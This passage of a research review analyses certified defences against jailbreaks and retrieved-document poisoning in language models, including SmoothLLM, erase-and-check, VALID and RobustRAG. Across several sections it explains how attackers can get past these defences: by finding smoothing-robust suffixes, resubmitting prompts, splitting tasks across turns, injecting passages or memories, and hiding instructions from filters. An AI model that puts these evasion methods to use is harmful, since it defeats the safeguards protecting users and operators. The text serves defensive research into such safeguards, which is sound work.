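The definition of ε applies to one suffix and averages over the random changes to it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead set ε from a success rate averaged over many suffixes, which can make a large difference.

Suppose 5% of attacks still work after six changes. Every suffix may work on 5% of its altered copies, in which case the vote stops almost every attack. Or one suffix in 20 may work on nearly all its copies and the others on none. The vote then almost always fails against that one suffix, so the defence stops only about 95% of attacks. Adding more copies doesn't help, because the suffix works on nearly all of them too. Telling these cases apart requires testing each suffix on many random copies and reporting how the success rates vary between suffixes.

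In the second case, an attacker can also search for the robust suffixes, for example by running SmoothLLM privately on an open model like Llama 2, trying 20 suffixes and keeping any that survive. If ε is 0.9 for such a suffix, the formula guarantees a defence probability of only about 0.15% in the 240-character example.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model assumes that the attacker can't see the random changes in advance or adjust the suffix while SmoothLLM is processing its copies, but it doesn't rule out adjusting the suffix between prompts.

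SmoothLLM makes new random changes each time, so an attacker can also succeed by submitting the same prompt repeatedly. If the defence stops each attempt with a probability of 95%, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with a probability of 64%. An operator who wants to limit the chance of any harmful answer therefore needs a defence probability much higher than 95% per prompt.

A measured ε describes how a known collection of attacks performs against a particular model under a particular kind of random change. It doesn't bound the success of an individual suffix in that collection or of a new attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted curves may not hold for other attacks and models, and recommend refitting them for each deployment.

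### SmoothLLM against known attacks

With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies reduced it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna. The defence was less effective against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

The random changes also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters swapped, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 64.3%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each, it fell from 33.8% to 24.8%, which is no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues nevertheless describe the OpenBookQA results as particularly close to those of the undefended model.

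To reduce this loss, they propose a variant that, as they describe it, returns the chatbot's answer to the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. This condition can't be right, because a fragile attack fails on the altered copies but works on the original prompt, so the variant would return the answer the attacker wanted. The condition is probably reversed. With a judge that looks for refusal phrases, it would make sense to return the original answer only if the chatbot refused none of the altered copies.

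### Rewriting the prompt

Typos damage a harmless question as much as they damage a plain-English jailbreak. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), who include all four SmoothLLM authors, therefore had a language model rewrite each copy of the prompt. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, can correct the spelling, change the tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarise, paraphrase or reformat the prompt. A small network chooses which of these rewrites to use for each prompt, and the answers go to a vote, as in SmoothLLM.

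The network learns to summarise or reformat suspicious prompts, which can remove a suffix or a fictional framing, and to change ordinary ones only slightly. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN gradually improves handwritten jailbreaks. "Reused" prompts had been generated against the undefended model, while "direct" attacks targeted the defended one. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older OpenAI model.

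| Defence | GCG, reused | PAIR, reused | AutoDAN, reused | PAIR, direct | AutoDAN, direct | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM (swaps) | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 58.7% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 84.4% |

SemanticSmooth did much better than SmoothLLM on ordinary instructions and against the attacks in plain English. Part of its advantage on PAIR may exist because the network that chooses the rewrites was trained on GCG and PAIR prompts, though not the ones in the test. When attackers targeted the defence directly, more than a third of the PAIR attacks and two-fifths of the AutoDAN attacks still succeeded.

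These figures aren't certificates, and it is hard to see how SemanticSmooth could have one. The proof for masking works because one can calculate how likely masking is to produce each altered copy from the original prompt and from the attacked one. Nobody can calculate this for every paraphrase a language model might write. The attacker's text might also influence the model that writes the paraphrase.

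Ji and colleagues also found that GCG suffixes are more meaningful than they look. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 attacked prompts, 83 of the paraphrases contained a recognisable strategy, such as asking for the answer as a software test or in Korean. In a separate test, people saw two paraphrases and one of Vicuna's answers to the original attacks, and picked the paraphrase that matched the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the suffixes work partly through such instructions, an attacker could try writing the same instruction in plain words, which random typos would be less likely to destroy.

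### Adding noise to embeddings

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, added noise to the embeddings of the user's prompt instead of changing its characters. Their defence, RESTA, runs ten noisy copies in parallel and takes a majority vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the answer. The model then completes the answer from the original prompt. This relies on chatbots usually continuing to refuse once they have begun with a refusal.

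On Vicuna, one setting of RESTA reduced GCG's success rate from 94% to 2% and PAIR's from 84.1% to 30.4%. The AlpacaEval score, measured here against different reference answers, fell from 61.5% to 50.3%. With SmoothLLM, 7% of GCG attacks and 65.8% of PAIR attacks succeeded, and the AlpacaEval score was 27.8%. The comparison somewhat favours RESTA, because Hase and colleagues varied its type and amount of noise and selected good settings for each attack, but ran SmoothLLM with its default settings.

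RESTA doesn't come with a certificate either, although a well-known theorem provides one for Gaussian noise. The noise setting described above only stretches or shrinks each embedding. Two tokens whose embeddings point in different directions therefore have almost no noisy versions in common, so the worst-case argument gives no guarantee when one replaces the other. Hase and colleagues also tested ordinary Gaussian noise, but ten votes are far too few to certify a useful radius. After generating the first 20 tokens, the model also processes the attacker's prompt without noise.

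### The case for conditional guarantees

Defenders of conditional guarantees can reply that the strict certificates for token changes cover only about two tokens, while a GCG suffix normally has 20, so these certificates give operators no guarantee against the attacks people actually use. Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue that it is more practical to state an assumption about attacks, measure how often it fails, and choose the defence's settings accordingly.

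This argument is persuasive when attackers copy published suffixes. The operator can test those suffixes and estimate how many will get through, and even a rough estimate is more useful here than a proof about two-token changes. The argument is much less persuasive when attackers design suffixes to survive the defence, because those suffixes may have a far higher ε than the ones the operator tested.

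Erase-and-check also defends against adversarial suffixes and doesn't need to assume that they are fragile, but it blocks more ordinary prompts. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it reduced Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 86.9% to 62.8%, which was still slightly better than the score with the swap version of SmoothLLM.

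## Certificates over prompt distributions, topics and retrieved passages

Token smoothing and erase-and-check certify how a filter labels altered prompts. Other methods bound how often a model fails on randomly drawn prompts, cap the probability that a chatbot gives a particular off-topic answer, or prove that a few false documents cannot change an answer. These methods work on models of any size because they don't have to bound individual neurons.

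### Failure rates on random prompts

To certify a failure rate, a tester chooses a distribution of prompts, samples from it and counts the failures. The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) turns this count into a confidence interval for the failure rate over the whole distribution.

Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts and the model fails on none of them. As with a unanimous vote in randomized smoothing, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.9901, so the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 1% of the distribution. (A two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end, gives 1.2%.)

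The bound applies only to that distribution. Suppose the tester had added 20 random tokens to each prompt. Even if 10⁶⁰ of the more than 10⁸⁹ possible suffixes were working jailbreaks, the chance of drawing one at random would be less than 1 in 10²⁹. The model could pass this test and still comply whenever an attacker used a suffix found by GCG.

Randomized smoothing and distributional certificates both count a model's answers to random inputs. Randomized smoothing then proves how far the count could fall if an attacker changed the input, but distributional certificates omit this step. A distributional certificate guarantees only an average over many prompts, not the result for any particular prompt, so it is weaker than a certificate that covers every input in a perturbation set.

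Establishing a low failure rate also takes many samples. Bounding the rate below one in a million requires about three million prompts without a failure.

### Certificates for bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* to measure whether models treat demographic groups differently. They gave each model prompts that differed only in the group mentioned, such as requests to continue a sentence about a profession for a man and for a woman. An automatic detector compared the answers.

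Each certificate covers a set of prompts that all begin with the same random prefix, drawn from one of three distributions. The first consists of random tokens. The second mixes instructions from several known jailbreaks and randomly replaces some of the tokens. The third adds noise to the embeddings of a known jailbreak, which is possible only with open models. Each certificate used 50 samples at 95% confidence and took one or two minutes for a reasonably fast model.

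The tests covered nine models, with 250 sets of prompts about gender and professions and 48 about racial stereotypes. With mixed jailbreaks on the profession prompts, the average bounds on the probability of unbiased answers were 22% to 42% for Mistral-7B, 44% to 67% for GPT-3.5, and 80% to 96% for GPT-4. With the main jailbreak unchanged, 99.9% of GPT-4's results were unbiased, so testing only that jailbreak would have missed the bias found with the mixed ones.

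However, 50 samples cannot show that a model is nearly free of bias. A model with 50 unbiased results out of 50 gets a lower bound of only 93%. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached this bound, but their true rates of biased answers could be anywhere from zero to 7%. The confidence interval accounts for the random choice of prefixes but not for mistakes by the bias detector, which agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases on the profession prompts.

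Chaudhary and colleagues say that their certificates describe average behaviour, because none of the prefix distributions is provably adversarial. ToolCert (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) gives certified lower bounds on how often an AI agent selects the right software tool when an attacker writes misleading tool descriptions, according to *CAGE* (2026).

### Certificates for conversations

*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies the same statistics to whole conversations. An attacker can approach a harmful goal through a series of questions that each look innocent. With no repeats, 100 possible questions yield about nine billion five-question conversations, far too many to test individually.

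Wang and colleagues took 68 harmful goals, 28 chemical or biological and 40 about cybercrime, from HarmBench, a public test collection. For each goal, they used language models to write questions about related people or books and kept 100 of the questions. They then connected questions with similar meanings to form a graph.

Wang and colleagues sampled conversations from four distributions. The first picks questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak. The second and third follow paths through the graph, with the second ending at any question and the third ending at one close to the harmful goal. The fourth favours questions closer to the goal after the model answers and less harmful ones after it refuses. They sampled 50 conversations for each goal and distribution, and counted a conversation as a failure if GPT-4o judged that at least one answer revealed the harmful information.

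The table gives median 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate.

| Model | Chemical and biological, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
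| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the highest lower bound, 72.1%, which corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50 conversations. This bound certifies that the model is unsafe on these conversations. Showing that a model is safe requires a low upper bound, and the lowest in the table is 10.6%, or about one conversation in ten.

The bounds for Claude Sonnet 4 vary widely with the prompt distribution. On cybercrime, its upper bound was 20.5% with random questions and jailbreaks, but the adaptive conversations gave a range of 19.5% to 46.7%. A tester who used only the jailbreaks would have certified a rate that an attacker could probably exceed just by reacting to refusals, and a more skilled attacker might exceed it by more.

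Wang and colleagues also compared their lower bounds with the failure rate when each question is asked alone. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified bound was more than five percentage points higher in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and distribution. Part of this difference must come from counting a conversation as a failure if any of its answers is harmful. If each question had an independent 20% chance of a harmful answer, a five-question conversation would fail 67% of the time. Compared with the failure rate for fixed five-question conversations, the certified bound was more than five points higher in only 22 of the 160 combinations.

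### Limiting a chatbot to one topic

Domain certification covers every possible prompt, including any jailbreak, but proves only a narrow property. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for assistants with a single job, such as answering medical questions. Its method, VALID, pairs the large model L with a small guide model G trained only on text about the permitted topic.

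When a user sends a prompt x, L proposes an answer y. VALID compares L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, with G(y), the probability that G writes the same text without seeing the prompt. If y has N tokens, VALID accepts it only when

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where the operator chooses k. If the answer fails the test, L proposes another, up to T times in total, after which the system declines to answer.

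The certificate follows almost directly. On any one attempt, the probability that the system outputs y is L(y|x) if y passes the test and zero if it doesn't. In both cases it is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). With T attempts, the probability is therefore at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x does not appear in this expression, so the limit is the same for every prompt. It also holds with certainty, because VALID computes both probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

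For example, take k = 2 and T = 1, so that L may give each token up to four times the probability that G does, on average. Suppose G gives each token of a ten-token off-topic answer a probability of 1%. If a jailbreak makes L almost certain to write this answer, the ratio rises to nearly 100 per token, and VALID rejects the answer. The answer can pass only if L gives its tokens an average probability of at most 4%, in which case L writes it at most about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. An attacker therefore gains nothing by making L more likely to produce the text.

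The test also rejects good answers. If L gives each token of a correct answer a probability of 90% and G gives it 5%, the ratio is 18 and VALID rejects the answer. G is not given the question, so it often assigns a low probability to a specific answer even when the question makes that answer obvious. Raising k lets more of these answers through but weakens the certificate. Allowing ten attempts instead of one also helps, and raises the limit only tenfold.

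### How tight the topic certificates are

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and G had 184 million parameters. The off-topic texts were questions and answers about subjects such as geography.

When k was set so that VALID rejected 10% of on-topic texts, the certified upper limit on probability was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic texts in each test. In the medical test, the median limit was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability L gave the same text after its ordinary prompt.

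For a collection of off-topic texts, Emde and colleagues report the limit for the worst one. In the medical test, they brought this limit below 10⁻⁵ by rejecting 15% of on-topic texts. They also measured accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, counting a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the full written answer. Accuracy fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

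These limits apply to each text separately. Even if every off-topic answer has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, a prompt could still lead to an off-topic answer every time if the model spread its probability over 100,000 such answers. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the limits over all off-topic texts, because there are too many and nobody can list them.

This affects their example of an operator who handles ten requests per second and will accept one answer from an off-topic collection per year. They recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. The operator receives about 315 million requests a year, so this limit is low enough for a single text. For a collection of 1,000 texts, the certificate would allow up to about 315 such answers a year.

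Using G's total probability of writing anything off-topic does not solve the problem. In the medical test, VALID distinguished the two kinds of text best at k = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of off-topic texts and 1% of on-topic ones. At that k, 2^(kN) is about 10³² for a 20-token answer. The certificate can therefore show that off-topic answers of this length are rare in total only if G produces them less than once in 10³² attempts. A language model trained on ordinary text is very unlikely to meet this condition.

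### Why VALID suits narrow assistants

VALID works best when the permitted topic has its own vocabulary and the operator has plenty of text about it. A guide trained on medical questions assigns a very low probability to an essay on tax fraud. A general assistant would need a guide trained on chemistry, programming, fiction and thousands of other subjects. That guide would also assign fairly high probabilities to many harmful answers, so VALID would accept them more often and the certificate would be weaker.

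An answer can also be on topic but wrong. Emde and colleagues note that a small guide often cannot distinguish a statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so a medical assistant could recommend a dangerous dose and pass the test. In another example, a tax chatbot tells a user to shower "once a year". The guide accepts "once a year" because it is also a sensible answer to a question about tax returns. Training L to repeat the question's subject in its answer would help.

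They also consider a prompt that asks L to begin with a string to which G assigns a very high probability. This could raise G's probability for the whole text enough for a harmful answer to pass. The limit still holds because it is based on G's probability for the complete text, but it is higher for such texts than for the harmful answer alone.

### Answering from each document separately

Many chatbots search the web or a database before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who publishes a page that the search returns can feed the model false claims or instructions. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model reads each retrieved passage separately and the system then combines the answers.

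For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose the search returns ten passages and an attacker inserts one at the top, which pushes out the lowest-ranked original. If five of the nine remaining originals lead to answer A, three to B and one to no answer, the attacker's passage can raise B only to four votes, so A still wins. In general, k′ inserted passages cannot change the answer if its lead among the remaining originals is greater than k′.

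The inserted passages can have any content and any length, so the perturbation set is far larger than the two-token changes that smoothing certifies. Certifying this larger set is possible because the boundaries between passages are known, which limits an attacker who controls one passage to one vote.

Written answers are harder to combine. *SMSR* (2026) reports tests of agents that store memories between sessions, in which an attack with a single injected memory succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system counted identical answers. The false answers had nearly the same wording, while the honest ones expressed "I don't know" in many different ways and split the vote. Grouping answers by their conclusion instead of their exact wording reduced the success rate to 13.3% on the same runs, and to 37.8% over a larger number of repetitions.

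RobustRAG solves this by counting keywords. It extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and prompts the model to answer the question from these keywords alone. If a keyword has to appear in two answers, an attacker with one passage cannot introduce "Fuji" as the highest mountain unless an uncorrupted passage also leads to an answer containing that word. The attacker can still control whether a keyword is kept if it appears in exactly one answer from the uncorrupted passages. To certify a question, the verifier runs the model on every combination of these borderline keywords and records the worst answer. If there are more than 15 of them, there are too many combinations to run, and the verifier does not certify the question.

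RobustRAG lowers the number of mentions a keyword needs when many passages lead to "I don't know". In the short-answer experiments, a single mention is enough if at most five passages produce an answer. An attacker could then introduce any keyword, but the published verification procedure seems to check only keywords from honest answers. If the researchers' code also leaves out the attacker's keywords, some of the certified accuracies for this version are too high.

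Another version of RobustRAG combines the passages at each token. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when reading each passage separately. One corrupted passage can change any of these sums by at most 1, so an attacker cannot change the leading token if it is far enough ahead. If the lead is smaller, the system may use the token that the model would choose without any passages, and the verifier follows both possibilities. The method can therefore certify several sentences of generated text.

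### Certified accuracy with one false passage

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering dataset and 50 requests for short biographies, using ten passages from Google Search for each. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with one inserted passage. The biography figures are average quality scores out of 100, assigned by GPT-3.5.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
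|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers (keywords) | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions (keywords) | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions (token by token) | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies (keywords) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Certified accuracy is much lower for short answers than for multiple choice. For short answers on RealtimeQA with keywords, 34% were certified correct, while 64% were still correct under the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. A short answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so a certified answer could also include false statements.

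Some of the token-by-token results for biographies are only estimates. When there were more than about 1,000 possible texts, Xiang and colleagues sometimes scored a random sample of 100 and used the lowest score. The sample may have missed a lower-scoring text, so these figures are not certified.

The certificates weaken as the number of false passages grows. When five of the ten passages are false, no question can be certified, because the five honest passages can give the right answer at most five votes, which the attacker's five can match. RobustRAG does not limit how many false passages the search returns, so an attacker who can get enough pages into the results defeats it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes defences for the retrieval step.

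Reading passages separately also prevents the model from combining facts. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither is enough on its own to determine where the film's director was born. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that can be answered from a single passage, and suggest splitting the others into simpler questions. Their method can also group several passages, which improves ordinary accuracy but lets one false passage affect the whole group.

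RobustRAG adds modest computing time because each of its ten readings covers only one passage. On one A100 GPU, it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Certification takes longer and requires the correct answer and a set of uncorrupted passages. Researchers can therefore measure certified accuracy on a test set, but an operator cannot certify the answer to a live question this way.

### Successors to RobustRAG

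Several later methods use more information about the passages, and their guarantees depend on additional assumptions. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents that the search engine ranks highly or rates as reliable. This makes sense if attackers struggle to get their documents to the top of the results, but Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it.

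*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid running the language model once per passage. It compares small groups of passages by their embeddings and chooses a group close to more than half of the others. More than half of the groups must be free of false passages. With ten passages and groups of two, two false passages leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, which is enough, but three leave only 21.

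On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, PRA-RAG answered 71% correctly and limited the attack's success to 1% when a fifth of the passages were false. However, Tan and colleagues certify only how far the chosen embedding can move, and even a small movement could change the model's answer. Their limit on this movement is three times a radius measured as an angle. No two vectors are more than 180 degrees apart, so the limit guarantees nothing once the radius reaches 60 degrees. They also say the method does not need honest and false passages to be clearly separated, but later assume such a separation to argue that the chosen group is honest.

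*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states this kind of assumption explicitly. The method measures how each passage changes the internal state of a second language model and removes the outliers. It provably keeps only honest passages if they are in the majority, have similar effects, and differ enough in effect from every false passage. A defender can't check the last condition without knowing which passages are false. An attacker can try to write a passage that violates it, so the guarantee, like SmoothLLM's, depends on how the attack behaves.

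*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) applies RobustRAG's method of reading each document separately to agents that must fill in a value before acting. In its tests, GPT-5.5 returned the attacker's value every time it read the altered document alone. When it read all the documents together, it returned that value in 72% or 85% of the attacked cases, depending on the rule for combining sources. The certified system takes a vote over the separate readings, so its guarantee holds even if the model returns the attacker's value for every altered document.

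The system requires the model to read the honest documents correctly. If the model misreads one during an attack, the system does not act. The guarantee fails only if the model reads the same wrong value from enough honest documents that this value wins with the attacker's vote.

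## What a certificate would guarantee for a frontier model

Suppose a developer puts erase-and-check in front of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) and announces that the model now has a certified safety filter. Users may conclude that the model is safe from jailbreaks. This conclusion needs five further premises:

- Attackers stay inside the perturbation set.
- The filter's label matches the harm that a prompt would lead to.
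- The certified system is the one that the developer has deployed.
- The test prompts resemble real requests.
- The developer can afford to run the certified procedure.

The proof doesn't establish any of these premises, so each needs evidence of its own.

### Attacks outside the perturbation set

The best argument for certifying robustness to small perturbations is that security-critical uses require at least that much. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes this argument and adds that proofs end the cycle of publishing defences and breaking them. Both points apply to erase-and-check, whose guarantee covers suffixes from search programs not yet written.

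But an attacker who can't use a suffix can reword the request. Rewording usually changes far more tokens than the best certificates for token replacement cover, which is about two. The suffix certificate applies to the new wording only if the filter flags it, and no certificate bounds how often the filter will do so across all possible wordings.

An attacker can also split a task over several messages. A filter that checks each message separately may correctly label each one safe, and certificates for harmful prompts don't apply to safe ones. A filter that checks the whole conversation is more likely to detect the purpose, and erase-and-check can treat the conversation as one long prompt. The certificate would then cover a suffix added to a conversation that the filter already flags, but not a task split so finely that the filter never flags anything. Developers have started to monitor more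 of the conversation. Anthropic now has a classifier that checks both sides of a suspicious exchange instead of only the answers. OpenAI has widened the context that its monitoring covers for users it considers high-risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

A fixed radius covers a tiny share of a long context. A radius of two tokens covers 10% of a 20-token request but only 0.002% of a 100,000-token file. An attacker who controls one paragraph of that file can change a hundred tokens as easily as two.

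Whoever writes a web page can include as much text as they like for an agent to read, and the text needn't look harmful. For example, "Send the report to this address" is an ordinary instruction unless a stranger wrote it. A filter that looks for harmful requests would correctly label the sentence safe, so a certificate for harmful requests wouldn't cover it. RobustRAG gives a better guarantee here by taking a vote over separate documents, but this doesn't help an agent that opens a single page.

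### Labels and real harm

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within a stated distance of the input, but the label may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that even an input an attacker has already altered can have a certificate.

Suppose a filter labels an incoming prompt safe, and a verifier proves that every prompt within two tokens of it gets the same label. An attacker can't have flipped the label by changing one or two tokens, because the filter would have labelled the original prompt safe too. But the attacker may have changed three or more tokens, or the prompt may be a harmful one that the filter would label safe however it was worded.

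A developer can reduce this problem by defining harm in terms of what a text asks for. Anthropic does this for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills that it released in June 2026. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it), low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses such as debugging. Researchers could try to certify a classifier's labels for these categories.

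However, the categories don't remove the need for context. Anthropic explains that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and with what authorisation, which the text of a prompt can't prove. It therefore aims to block the whole high-risk category until it can better limit access to trusted users. This makes the label easier to apply, but legitimate security professionals lose access.

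The right label can also change while the text stays the same. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so a request might leave the blocked category when a competitor releases a better model. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A certificate only shows that a set of texts share a label, not that the label is still right.

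Certified accuracy also counts all missed prompts equally, so a filter with 99% certified accuracy could still miss the most dangerous 1% of requests. By contrast, Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find out about it.

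### Certified systems and deployed systems

Deployed filters change often. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A certificate for the original classifier would have been out of date within three weeks.

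The obvious remedy is to certify every new version. For erase-and-check, this takes one run of the filter on each test prompt, which developers would do anyway to measure ordinary accuracy. Smoothing takes longer: Chen and colleagues needed two weeks on eight GPUs for all their filters and kernels, but a developer with one filter and more GPUs could finish much sooner.

Additional safeguards don't invalidate a certificate for harmful prompts as long as they can only block. If the certified filter flags a prompt, the system blocks it even if a second classifier labels it harmless. But a certificate for the public system wouldn't hold for users who are exempt from some of its safeguards. For example, Anthropic gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI gives selected testers access to more of its model's cybersecurity skills.

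Some newer safeguards are also hard to separate from the model they protect. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and needs very little compute, and for GPT-5.6 OpenAI added classifiers that use activations. Retraining the main model changes the probe's inputs, so a certificate for the probe would no longer hold even if the probe stayed the same. Smoothing a probe, or using it in erase-and-check, would also require running the main model on every altered copy of the prompt.

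### Test prompts and real requests

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, and Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on standard image collections carry over to other data. They add that a certified radius means little unless one knows how far apart ordinary inputs are. AdvBench, as a test set for filters, has similar weaknesses because its 520 requests are short and mostly state their purpose openly.

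Developers have much better data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, and on others in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention. A developer could certify a filter on such conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately hard cases don't represent average traffic. Certified accuracy measured on those cases wouldn't represent it either.

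Even a perfect sample of past requests would eventually stop representing new ones, because attackers would send more of whatever the filter misses. Testing more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for this change.

### What certification costs

A million queries on a 100-token prompt use 100 million tokens, which cost about $400 at an assumed price of $4 per million input tokens. The table applies the same price to other procedures and to a prompt of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

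| Procedure | 100-token prompt | 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter once | $0.0004 | $0.40 |
| Erase-and-check, suffix of up to 20 tokens | $0.008 | $8.40 |
| Erase-and-check, one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | $0.65 | about $800,000 |
| Smoothing with 10,000 queries | $4 | $4,000 |
| Smoothing with a million queries | $400 | $400,000 |

These figures leave out the filter's instructions, its answers, and any model that fills in masked tokens. But a small filter may use far less compute per token, and with suffixes it can often reuse its computation on the opening shared by all the shortened versions.

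At $400 per prompt for one filter and kernel, certifying Chen and colleagues' 50-prompt test set would cost $20,000, and certifying a 1,000-prompt set would cost $400,000. A large developer could afford either for each major release. A live service with ten requests per second receives about 315 million requests a year, and certifying all of them would cost $126 billion.

Certifying live requests would also be nearly pointless for a safety filter. The certificates cover only prompts that the filter labels harmful, and the system blocks those prompts with or without a certificate.

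The developer does have to run the certified procedure on every live request. For erase-and-check with short prompts and suffixes, this costs less than a cent. For smoothing with Chen and colleagues' very low threshold, catching a borderline prompt reliably takes about 100,000 copies, which cost $40. Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing is easy to run in parallel, so it needn't be slow, but running it in parallel doesn't reduce the cost.

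Developers are trying to use less computation on each request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's enhanced classifiers take much less computation and refuse fewer requests than the previous generation of defences. The suffix version of erase-and-check might fit into such a system, but smoothing with thousands of queries per request would take too much computation.

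### The cryptographic limit on filters

A better filter would recognise more harmful prompts, but for some models no fast filter can recognise them all. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this using time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that reading it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can speed up by using more computers in parallel.

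The proof constructs a model that has enough time to recover and follow instructions hidden in this way. The filter runs much faster than the model, so it doesn't have time to recover them and can't distinguish a prompt with a hidden instruction from an innocent one. It must therefore either let the harmful prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

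- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have plausible constructions, but these rely on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter has no full access to the model's weights and architecture when it is in use, although its developers can query the model while training it.
- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them. Otherwise it could simply block everything.

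Even then, the theorem shows only that such a model exists, not that today's models are like it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the result to every filter-based system, which goes further than the theorem does. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency) in 2016. Quanta Magazine also reports that later experiments exploited a similar gap between the filters and the models of several commercial chatbots.

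The theorem is consistent with the certificates for filters, because erase-and-check guarantees detection only of requests that the filter recognises, and the theorem is about prompts that the filter can't recognise. But for a model like the one in the proof, no fast external filter could be certified against every harmful prompt and still let ordinary prompts through.

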